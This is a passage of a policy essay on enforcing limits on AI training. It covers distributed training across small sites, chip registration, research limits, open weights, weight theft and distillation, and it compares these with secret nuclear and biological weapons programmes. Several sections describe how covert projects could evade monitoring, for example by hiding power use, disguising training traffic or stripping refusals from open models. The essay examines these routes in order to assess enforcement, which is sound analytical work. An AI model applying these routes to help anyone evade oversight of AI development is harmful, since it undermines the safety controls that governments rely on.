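Clark thought that such methods would undermine policies that rely on watching large data centres. Developers have since used related methods to train much larger models over the internet. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe a model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). In March 2026, they called its training run the largest of its kind. Anyone with suitable chips could join or leave during the run.

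A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. By that rule, Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times as much as INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model trained over the internet by early 2025. But GPT-4 took more than 40 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much. The largest published run of this type would have been legal even under the superintelligence treaty's compute limit, although the treaty would have required monitoring.

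Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent in the same comparison. Covenant-72B had the benefit of newer, better data and methods, so dividing the run may still have hurt its performance. Other attempts have gone less well. An early version of Psyche Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained over the internet, scored 24.2 per cent, about what guessing would get.

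The project could also recruit strangers in public and reward them through a blockchain, whereas a covert project would have to acquire and maintain every site itself without attracting attention. Even with open recruitment, fewer participants joined than planned, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

Researchers who have studied the question nevertheless think sizeable training runs across many small sites are feasible at extra cost, though nobody has publicly demonstrated one at the frontier. Leading companies and small groups continue to publish better methods, according to Barnett, so the extra cost will probably fall.

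### Finding a run that has no single site

Splitting a training run across many sites makes searching for large buildings much less useful, but the run still needs at least as many chips as it would at one site. Chip tracking is therefore the most direct countermeasure. Under the superintelligence treaty, governments would first locate most existing chips and move them to monitored sites, leaving few to scatter. This depends on good records, because as long as a million or more H100-equivalents remain untraced, there are enough for a large run, wherever their owners keep them.

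The treaty's first draft required owners to register any cluster with more processing power than 16 H100s and forbade them to link smaller clusters for a joint training run. The second rule was hard to enforce, since someone caught with one small cluster could deny that it was part of anything larger. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) proposes that owners also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s combined.

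Limiting memory is useful because each site has to store its share of the model and the working data for training it. Using a simulation, MIRI estimates that the new rule would nearly double the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and require five times as many sites. The direction of this effect is more credible than its exact size because the simulation extends published experiments to scales that nobody has tried. MIRI had not yet published the full report when it announced these results in April 2026.

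A developer that spreads training over more sites has more purchases, leases, electricity accounts and wages to disguise. Financial investigators could look for many small chip orders that lead back to the same buyer, although only two of the eight proposals reviewed by Koopmanschap and Barten include financial intelligence. Barnett says internet providers could also look for the traffic patterns of a joint training run, but that a competent adversary might be able to disguise them.

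MIRI thinks a secret frontier-scale run would require tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting every one to install and maintain equipment, and that the organisers could not rely on all the technicians to stay silent. But a technician who services a small rack of computers may not know what it is for, so many of them could not report much even if they wanted to.

An investigator who finds one site may be able to trace the others through network records, payments or staff, and a project with thousands of sites offers many more starting points than a single concealed building. MIRI, which wrote the treaty, concludes that such an operation would be highly unlikely to stay secret, but it assumes that the treaty is in force and that governments have already collected most of the chips. No country currently requires owners to register clusters this small.

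The two trends also reinforce each other. As methods improve, a training run split across sites needs fewer of them to reach the same capability, and so fewer chips, payments and technicians. The countermeasures work better against a project trying to match the frontier than against one aiming for a capability the frontier passed years ago.

### Slowing the research

Governments could also try to slow the improvement in methods. Under the formula, if restrictions on research reduced the yearly gain from 3 times to 1.5 times, the hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 5.1 years to match today's threshold instead of 1.9. The reduction is hypothetical, but even partial success could give governments several more years. Barnett argues that governments would probably need some limits on research to restrain AI progress for more than a few months.

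The mildest version would limit publication by requiring developers to submit certain results to an official reviewer, who could delay or forbid their release. Scher cites two American precedents. The Atomic Energy Act makes information about nuclear weapons design secret by default, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government block the publication of patent applications that affect national security. Such rules would be harder to apply to AI because much of the research is semi-public, for example in shared code repositories.

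Keeping methods secret would mainly affect projects that depend on other people's work, which probably includes most covert ones. Leading companies already keep many methods private, and Mertens and colleagues found in their data that such techniques contributed about as much to efficient small models as shared progress did. But these secrets are often small enough for an employee to remember and take to another job. Scher expects that even if secrecy succeeded, outsiders would still have whatever the open research community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier. A government also cannot withdraw a method once researchers have published it, and Barnett classes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

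A ban on pursuing the research goes further and is harder to check, since many useful methods began as experiments on fewer than eight H100s. Scher suggests that inspectors focus on the point where a project tries to use its results. A covert team might develop a method on a few hidden chips and then want a large, monitored cluster for the main training run. Inspectors could check the training code there for undeclared methods, perhaps with automated tools. This would not affect training that stayed on hidden chips, but it would keep the new method off the largest clusters.

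*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that limits on compute may slow research even without a ban, because researchers without large clusters may overlook methods that only work well at scale. The effect would be weaker for improvements in training data, which may account for most of the recent gains, according to the Epoch essay. It would also be weaker if researchers who lost access to large clusters became better at finding methods for small ones.

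Research limits have drawbacks that chip controls mostly avoid. The improvements that help a hidden cluster also make AI cheaper for hospitals, universities and small companies, and a broad ban would stop work unrelated to dangerous capabilities. Researchers could move to a country that refused to take part. A state running a secret research programme would be no more willing to open it to inspectors than a military data centre, and a state without such a programme would struggle to prove it had none.

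The case for limits is strongest for research that directly weakens enforcement, such as better methods for training across many small sites. The superintelligence treaty would restrict such work. A narrow ban would affect fewer people, and ordinary users would lose little. But companies that want to connect several large data centres use closely related methods and would probably oppose it.

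## Obtaining a capable model without training one

Compute thresholds apply to training runs, so a group can avoid them by obtaining a model that someone else has trained. It can download a model with published weights or steal the weights of a private one. It can also use distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's outputs.

### Downloading open weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model gets a finished model that they can run on their own chips, adapt and pass on. The developer cannot see what they do with it or take it back. A limit on training runs does not apply to them, because they did not train the model. If they rent chips, they look like any other small customer to the cloud company.

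The best open-weight models still need data-centre hardware. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai published on 16 June 2026, was probably the most capable of them at the time, according to the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI tested it on cloud servers with H200s and newer chips. But models small enough for a consumer graphics card match frontier performance within a year or less, according to a 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

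Using these models is cheap. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had several of them attempt an attack on a simulated company network. An attempt of 100 million tokens cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

Adapting a model can also take very little compute. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Covenant-72B, training a 72-billion-parameter model on another 100 million tokens takes about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or about 30 chip-hours on H100s. Renting them for that time would cost less than $100, though a model of this size needs several chips to hold it. Companies openly adapt other developers' models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Anysphere built the Composer 2 model in its coding tool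 Cursor on a version of Kimi, from the Chinese developer Moonshot.

Publishing the weights also removes most protection against misuse. A company that runs its own model can monitor customers, block requests and ban accounts. Once someone downloads the weights, the only remaining protection is the model's own refusals, which users can remove. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions about hacking but none of ten tasks that involved developing software exploits.

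### How far open models lag behind closed ones

The best closed models, whose developers keep the weights and sell access, are ahead of the open ones. Epoch AI measures the gap as a delay. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model and found the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average delay was four months. This test is lenient because the open model counts as having caught up even if there is only a small chance that it is really the better one. If Epoch required the open model to score higher outright, the delay would be six months.

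Other estimates cover general capability or only cyber skills:

| Estimate | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general capability, January to May 2026 | Best available each day | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| CAISI, general capability | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI, cyber | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated network attacks | GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
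| Epoch AI, cyber, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI's two results differ because a long attack requires more than the individual skills involved. The simulated network requires 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI gives this result less weight because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and the networks lack the active defenders a well-protected company would have.

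Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in cyber capabilities, so the gap has narrowed on its tests. Epoch's estimate of the lag in general capabilities, however, grew from 3 months to 4. The two organizations' methods differ too much to support a forecast.

The true lag is probably longer than most of these figures. Open-weight developers seem to tune their models harder for public tests, and *How far behind are open models* finds that the gap is almost twice what such tests show. That would turn Epoch's four months into nearly eight. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show the same pattern. The model scored 75 per cent on a public software test, against 81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but 42 against 78 on one that CAISI has never published.

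All these estimates also measure the lag from a closed model's release. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, so a rival that matched it four months after release would have been ten months behind OpenAI's own staff.

### Stealing weights

A thief who copies a developer's weights gets a frontier model with no lag, possibly one the developer has never released. The theft bypasses every control on training, along with the developer's monitoring of users. Running the model takes the same kind of hardware the developer uses, but far less of it if the thief needs only a few copies. The weights do not include the training data or the expertise to build the next model.

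A model's weights can run to terabytes, but copying them is trivial for someone with unrestricted access, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). Developers can make theft harder by limiting how fast data leaves the building. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer at a gigabit per second, but more than nine days at 10 megabits per second, which gives security staff time to notice the theft.

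A RAND report defines five levels of security for model weights. The first protects against amateur hackers, and the fifth, SL5, has to withstand the most capable state agencies. These agencies may have more than 1,000 staff and can spend years on one operation. They can recruit insiders and tamper with hardware as well as attack computers. Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, told AI Frontiers that only SL5 would protect a strategically vital American AI project against a rival such as China.

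Nevo also said in April 2025 that there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and be sure that nobody could extract its weights. Defences may have improved since then, but better engineering may not soon remove the conflict between protecting a model's weights and selling access to the model, which requires connecting it to something. A model is easiest to protect when only a few employees can use it. Strict security standards could therefore push more development out of public view, unless they come with a right of access for auditors.

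Nevo expects SL5's strictest rules to apply only to the small groups who need direct access to the full weights, so a whole company would not have to work in a sealed building. But vetting those groups could be slow, partly because nearly half of the world's top AI researchers come from China by some counts. Lower levels of security would still keep out most criminals, who cannot mount the kind of operation that SL5 has to stop.

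### Distillation

A distiller collects a stronger model's answers, ideally with the reasoning behind them, and trains its own model to imitate them without obtaining the original weights. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The dispute is about companies that do it to a competitor's model without permission.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot alone, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*. The Indian news site ThePrint reports that Anthropic named seven Chinese laboratories and linked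 the largest campaign to Alibaba.

Three US agencies support these accusations, which come from a competitor. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies and calls distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of their development strategy. It concludes that distillation lets them develop frontier models much faster and more cheaply. China has publicly rejected the claims, according to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

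The amount of compute that distillation saves is hard to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both of the usual legal thresholds. The model scores about as well on Epoch's index as Grok 4, which came out six months earlier and took roughly 86 times as much compute. Both compute figures are estimates, and Grok 4's is speculative. Better training methods also explain part of the difference, and outsiders cannot separate their effect from that of distillation.

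Distillation still requires chips. The agencies count the extracted text in billions of tokens, whereas Covenant-72B trained on about 1.1 trillion, so the distiller must start with a model that is already capable. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, says that distillation works well only above some minimum amount of compute, but gives no figure. The accused companies all have large budgets and research staff, so their conduct is poor evidence of what a small group could do alone.

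A small group can benefit from distillation done by others. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* reports Anthropic's claim that Z.ai extracted cyber skills from American models while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai then published that model's weights. If the claim is true, people who download the weights can use a capability without the supervision that Anthropic applied when selling it.

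### What this does to the futility argument

Koonin's remark that anyone can copy a finished model in seconds is most convincing here. A government could enforce a training limit perfectly and still not stop a non-state group from using a model roughly as capable as the frontier models of six months or a year earlier. If any model above a fixed level of capability is dangerous, the group does not need the hidden cluster described in the previous section, because it can wait for somebody to publish such a model.

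But the group can only download capabilities that someone has already trained. Its suppliers are well-known companies, and one of the most important, Z.ai, is listed on a stock exchange. The Chinese government could restrict what they publish. The US government has much less power over them because they are outside its jurisdiction, not because they are hidden. Rules that slow the leading developers would also affect downloaders some months later, because the companies that publish open weights learn from the leaders.

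It is less clear whether people who only obtain models could advance the frontier. Copying a model gives them, at best, the same capabilities. Anthropic argues that a chip shortage also slows research, because finding better methods takes many experiments and therefore a great deal of compute. A downloaded model that could do research would give a small team help it could not otherwise afford, but the team would still need a large cluster to test its ideas at scale. As AI takes over more of the research, a group's ability to advance the frontier may depend on how many copies of a model it can run.

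### Limits on release and access

Governments can act before a developer publishes a model but have few options afterwards. They could require independent tests before publication and forbid developers from publishing models above a certain level of danger. The United States has moved in the opposite direction. According to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026), the White House planned in August 2026 to exempt lower-cost open models from its voluntary review of advanced AI. American officials have considered making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, but by November they had not restricted the Chinese developers.

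Closed models leave more room for control. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports that new safeguards have cut the data distillers collect from Claude by 90 to 99 per cent. The figure is the company's own and describes early results. The safeguards also cannot undo earlier extraction, and distillers can buy records of other customers' legitimate conversations, a practice Tom's Hardware considers much harder to prevent.

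The US Commerce Department imposed a cruder limit on 12 June 2026, when it told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers because it could not check every user's nationality in real time. The episode shows that a government can force the withdrawal of a closed model within days, though this did considerable harm to people who had done nothing wrong.

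### Preparing for misuse

If restrictions only delay the spread of a capability, the delay is useful to the extent that defenders use the time. AISI describes the lag as a short window in which organisations can use the best closed models to strengthen their systems before attackers get similar models without safeguards. Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview for this purpose. The company says the model helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

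Open models can help defenders too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 while defending itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic quoted there objects that criminal groups can change their tactics in a week, faster than hospitals can. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, since vaccinating a population takes longer than updating a browser. Dario Amodei cites them as a reason to worry about more capable open-weight models.

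### The case for open weights

Open weights let a hospital or a bank use AI without sending its data to another company, and let researchers study safety problems that they cannot examine without access to the weights. The developer cannot change or withdraw the model once people depend on it, which Anthropic's customers had reason to value in June. But this also means that a dangerous release cannot be reversed.

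Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, so competition also pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* points out. The Trump administration supports open weights partly because they give start-ups a cheaper alternative to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront* reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang has urged the administration to avoid "premature restrictions", in a letter that Microsoft and Palantir also signed but Anthropic did not. Both sides have money at stake, since Nvidia sells more chips if many companies run their own models and Anthropic sells access to a closed one.

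The Manhattan Institute proposes legal protection for American developers that cooperate against theft and distillation, because competition law now makes such cooperation risky. In return, the developers would regularly publish capable open-weight models that had passed an independent risk evaluation. The institute concedes that few models would be both strong enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish. A model no more capable than those already available would add little danger, so the evaluators would mainly have to judge what a new release would let people do that they could not already do.

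## What secret weapons programmes show

Governments have spent decades trying to stop one another from building weapons in secret, and both sides of the argument about AI cite the results. Koonin concludes that nuclear controls partly worked because inspectors had plants and materials to look for, but notes that Iraq, North Korea and Libya still evaded them for a time. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) suggest ten ways to check compliance with an AI agreement, using nuclear inspections as one precedent.

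### Iraq's nuclear programme

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to acquire nuclear weapons and to let the IAEA check its nuclear material. In 1982, the year after Israel bombed its Osirak reactor, Iraq began secret work on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235 until the uranium can fuel a bomb. Davis and Kay, who both later inspected the remains of the programme, estimate in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* that it cost $5 billion to $10 billion over ten years and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers.

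The main plant, at Tarmiya, used huge electromagnets to separate uranium, a method the United States had tried in the 1940s and then abandoned. American analysts had ruled it out for Iraq because it was slow and inefficient, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. No export rule covered the components. Iraq ordered the iron magnet cores from Europe in a rough form to avoid suspicion, and finished them at home. It rejected gaseous diffusion, another method, partly because it expected the purchases to attract attention. Export monitoring had therefore pushed Iraq towards a worse method, but one that nobody was watching for.

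IAEA inspectors visited Iraq's nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha twice a year throughout the secret weapons programme. Thorne (1992), in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*, writes that the areas they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. Their job was to check the material Iraq had declared, and some of the secret work went on in other buildings on the site. The IAEA could have demanded a special inspection, but it had never used that power anywhere, and no government had asked it to do so in Iraq.

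The programme came to light only because Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990 and lost the war that followed. During the fighting, an American aircraft diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at Tarmiya, and reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of the building. In April 1991 the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. Iraq said Tarmiya was a transformer factory, but the first team to reach it noticed that its electricity supply was far too large for one. A defector described the enrichment work. In late June inspectors arrived unannounced at a military compound, saw about 100 trucks leaving by the back, chased them and photographed the magnets on board. On 7 July Iraq admitted to the programme and to nearly 400 tonnes of unreported uranium.

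Eight of the 70 separators planned for Tarmiya's main building were running when the bombing began. At full capacity the plant could have produced enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, though Davis and Kay were not sure Iraq could have got all 70 to work. They thought Iraq was 18 to 30 months from having the material for its first bomb.

The IAEA had dismantled Iraq's nuclear programme by the end of 1998, when its inspectors left the country. *Timeline Iraq* (Baute, 2004) describes the next four years from the point of view of the IAEA office responsible. Satellite images could not show whether nuclear work had resumed, defectors told stories that nobody could check, and foreign officials accepted the most pessimistic interpretations uncritically. The inspectors returned in November 2002, and by 7 March 2003 they had carried out 247 inspections and found no sign of a revived programme.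 The United States and its allies still invaded that month, and their own search afterwards did not contradict the inspectors' findings. Foreign governments had failed to detect Iraq's programme in the 1980s, and in 2002 they wrongly believed that it had been revived.

### Iran, Syria and the Soviet Union

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group told a press conference in Washington that Iran was secretly building nuclear facilities at Natanz and Arak (NDU Press, *The International Atomic Energy Agency's Decision to Find Iran in Non-Compliance, 2002-2006*, 2012). Iran had begun work at Natanz around 2000. It had designed the plant for about 50,000 centrifuges, the spinning cylinders that most modern plants use to enrich uranium, according to Critical Threats. American analysts may have found Natanz before the exiles did. Arms Control Wonk (2006) cites a report that they had been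 studying the site for about a year, using satellite images and purchasing records, and had already briefed the IAEA.

PBS (2003) reported that Iran then acknowledged it had been working on centrifuges for 18 years. The research had therefore stayed secret much longer than the large plant built to apply it.

Iran's second enrichment plant, Fordow, was much smaller, with room for about 3,000 centrifuges. Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* dates the start of construction to between 2002 and 2004. Iran told the IAEA about the plant on 21 September 2009, four days before the American, British and French leaders announced its existence, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. Iran had probably learned that the three governments knew about the plant. It planned to start Fordow in 2011, so the exposure came about two years before the plant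 could have produced anything. Iran later enriched uranium at both sites, and the United States bombed them in June 2025.

Syria began building a reactor in its eastern desert in about 2001 with North Korean help, according to intelligence that the US government published in April 2008. The reactor could have produced plutonium for bombs. American analysts had noticed the building in satellite images but could not tell what it was, because the Syrians had put false walls and a roof around it. Photographs taken inside revealed in 2007 that it was a reactor. Israel bombed the building that September without telling the IAEA, which concluded in 2011 that it had very likely been a reactor.

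The Soviet Union's biological weapons programme was larger and lasted longer. The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention bans such weapons but provides no inspections, and the government then expanded its programme behind a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. Tens of thousands of people worked on the programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed infected meat, and foreign scientists disagreed for years about whether to believe it. The director of one Biopreparat institute, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989, and President Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992.

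| Programme | Years from start to exposure | What identified it | Stage it had reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, enrichment | 9 | Defeat in war, unrestricted inspections, a defector | First machines running |
| Iran, Natanz | About 2 | Intelligence agencies and exiles | Under construction |
| Iran, Fordow | 5 to 7 | Probably Western intelligence | Construction well advanced |
| Syria, reactor | About 6 | Photographs from inside | Nearly complete |
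| Soviet biological weapons | More than 15 | A defector | In full operation |

### What made the difference

The table includes only programmes that somebody found, so it makes discovery look more certain than it is. South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before its president told the world in 1993.

Still, outsiders discovered all four nuclear projects in the table before the plants had produced enough material for a bomb. Making this material takes years and a large plant, so investigators had time to make mistakes. They had much less evidence to work from with biological weapons, because a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or anthrax. Even after 66 people died, investigators could not be sure what the Soviet Union was doing.

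The right to enter sites mattered more than overhead images. From the air, Tarmiya looked as if it could be a missile factory or centrifuge plant, but inspectors who walked through it soon realised it was neither. A visit would also have exposed Syria's false walls. After its experience in Iraq, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors more information and wider access in the countries that accept it. Baute thinks Iraq could not have hidden most of its work at Tuwaitha from inspectors with those powers.

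Insiders helped to expose most of these programmes, usually after years of silence. Iraq's programme employed 27,000 people, but none publicly defected with decisive information until the country had lost a war. Insiders' accounts were most useful when inspectors could check them on the ground, as they could in 1991 but not in 1999.

Governments also had to want to know whether a country had a secret weapons programme. Davis and Kay suggest that Iraq benefited from American support in its war with Iran. The IAEA had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, so it would probably have refused a tip about Tarmiya. The Biological Weapons Convention let a country complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

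### The test ban of 1963

The negotiators of the 1963 test ban knew they could not check everything. Seismometers could detect most underground nuclear explosions but could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, so a complete ban would have required visits to suspicious sites. Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of visits or on other points of procedure. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each could detect the other's explosions from a distance, and continued testing underground for nearly three decades.

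The argument about whether states could evade a nuclear test ban resembles the one about hidden training runs. Daley describes how a state could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a very large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but the state would have had to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide every other trace. Opponents of a full ban assumed this would be easy, while supporters stressed how hard it would be. An international group of scientists then spent two decades developing and testing detection methods, which became part of the 1996 comprehensive test ban treaty, though the treaty has still not entered into force.

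An AI agreement could make the same compromise by covering only large training runs. Exempting small runs would probably matter more than exempting underground tests did, because underground tests remained as large and expensive as before, while small training runs produce more capable models each year.

### Chips and fissile material

Fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or plutonium in a nuclear bomb, is the usual comparison for AI chips. Both are hard to make, and nobody can build a bomb without fissile material or an advanced AI system without chips.

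Governments can control the production of chips more easily than that of enriched uranium in some respects. Iraq bought uranium from Brazil, Niger and Portugal, extracted more from fertiliser production, and built its own enrichment machines, but no state can yet build a secret factory for frontier chips. Chips are also needed in much larger quantities. Iraq needed roughly 15 kilograms of highly enriched uranium for a bomb, which one person could carry, while a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month takes 100,000 H100s, or 12,500 servers.

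Sceptics reply that chips, unlike bomb-grade uranium, have millions of lawful users. Hardly anyone outside a government has a reason to own highly enriched uranium, so any unexplained kilogram is alarming, while a thousand unexplained chips may have an innocent explanation, such as a start-up's bankruptcy. Inspectors would have to check far more owners, most of them harmless, and smugglers can hide their orders among ordinary ones.

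Chips also lose their value within years, whereas uranium-235 has a half-life of 700 million years, so a hidden stock of it stays dangerous indefinitely. This helps governments that want to keep a covert project away from the frontier, because they only have to stop new chips from reaching it. But it also makes lawful owners less willing to tolerate delays. If a chip is useful for five years, a six-month wait for an inspector uses up a tenth of its working life, a much larger share than a nuclear plant would lose.

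### Data centres and enrichment plants

Koonin writes that nobody can hide a centrifuge plant in a laptop. The same is true of 100,000 AI chips, and their heat and power use make them more conspicuous than a small centrifuge plant. Davis and Kay considered a plant of a thousand centrifuges, enough to make material for several bombs a year, relatively easy to conceal.

Tarmiya is a closer match. Its substation could supply 175 MW, enough for roughly 130,000 to 175,000 H100s, and the site had no visible air defences and few fences. Foreign intelligence agencies failed to identify it for years, so a large power supply does not guarantee discovery. Satellites have improved greatly since then. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) describes how researchers with no access to secret information found sites for about 320 new Chinese missile silos in 2021. China had covered the construction with inflatable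 domes, which were easy to recognise from space.

But data centres, unlike silos, have civilian uses. Wasil and colleagues suggest that a state could hide a data centre's electricity use by putting it inside a power station, or hide its heat by releasing it into a lake. Inspectors inside an enrichment plant can also wipe surfaces for uranium particles, and sometimes find them even after the owner has cleaned the building. Chips carry no such residue after a forbidden training run, so inspectors would need records made during the run.

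Daley therefore places frontier computing between missile silos and biotechnology. Data centres are large and depend on a narrow supply chain, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and the armed forces. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not check rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast already assumes that developers can spread training over many small sites and that methods improve quickly. But it relies on equipment that nobody has yet installed and on states giving one another access.

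### Copied weights and pathogens

A finished AI model is more like a pathogen than a bomb because it is easy to reproduce. Each additional bomb requires new material, but a laboratory can grow a large stock of bacteria from one vial, and anyone who has a model's file can copy it. Controls on the original producer therefore do little once someone else has a sample of the pathogen or a copy of the model.

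Koonin says the remaining controls differ, because DNA suppliers can screen orders but AI offers "no sequence to flag". This is largely right for a model running on its owner's chips, but less so for one on rented chips. A stolen model also needs hardware for as long as it runs, while a contagious disease spreads on its own once released.

AI may weaken the biological controls too. Koonin warns that models could design harmful sequences that are not on the screening lists and reduce the expertise needed to make them.

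### Civilian demand

Koonin thinks that most countries lost little by giving up nuclear weapons, because they had no other use for them, but that AI's many civilian users would resist limits on it.

Nuclear technology, like AI, has civilian uses. Iraq's and Iran's declared nuclear work gave both countries trained staff and a plausible explanation for their purchases. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deals with this by allowing peaceful use under inspection. A government could similarly license large AI training runs instead of banning them. Civilian nuclear power operates on a smaller scale, however, with only about 400 reactors worldwide, and their operators have expected inspectors from the start.

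Koonin's scale therefore works best for finished models, small training runs and the computations inside a known data centre, all of which are at least as hard to detect as biological weapons. He underestimates how visible frontier training is, since a frontier site is closer to an enrichment plant in size, power use and dependence on rare equipment.

### What partial success meant

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Nine have them today. Inspections explain only part of the difference, because many governments relied on an ally's weapons or decided that they did not need their own. Koonin accepts that controls slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, but only where the United States and its allies kept up pressure on particular states.

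Iraq never got a bomb, although the Washington Institute's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapons Program* estimates that it would probably have had a small arsenal by the mid-1990s if it had not invaded Kuwait. Inspectors failed to find its programme in the 1980s, but they kept it from restarting in the 1990s, when they had wider powers and the backing of sanctions. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, even though other governments had known about its plutonium programme for more than a decade.

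Nuclear controls had an advantage over AI controls because the technology they restricted changed more slowly. Enrichment also became easier to hide as centrifuges replaced older machines, but this took decades, so a ten-year delay was worth having. AI methods improve much faster. Ten years of controls might keep a state behind its rivals, but the state would probably reach today's capabilities well before the ten years were over.

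## How far a covert project could get, and what follows if it is found

Iraq's enrichment programme stayed secret for nine years and never produced a bomb. A hidden AI project could also run out of time before it achieved anything. The time it would need depends mainly on how many chips it has and how quickly its methods improve, and forecasters have begun to estimate both.

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, is one of the few detailed attempts. The project, a small forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, presents the scenario as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China regulate frontier AI jointly, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They take control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides can audit.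 Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, report that the monitoring equipment would add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre, and that the group gives something like Plan A only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

### A project with half a million hidden chips

The forecasters assume that China would cheat if it could. They estimate that the two governments could trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Scott Alexander (2026), a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that most chips are in data centres too large to hide, and that the manufacturers' customer records would lead to many of the others. He treats the remaining 1.5 per cent as chips that a government might have hidden.

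In one branch of the scenario, a covert project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 0.25 per cent of the some 200 million in the world by the start of 2029. About half of the 200 million are used for declared AI research, which therefore has roughly 200 times as much compute as the covert project. Even before the agreement, a leading company would have had about 30 times as much compute as the covert project.

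The group's own estimates allow for a larger project. It thinks a competent Chinese effort that began a year before the agreement could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That is 200,000 to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, and the group puts an 80 per cent chance on the true figure falling in that range. At one point the median was about 1.5 million, three times the figure in the branch, before the group allowed for the chance that someone would discover the project.

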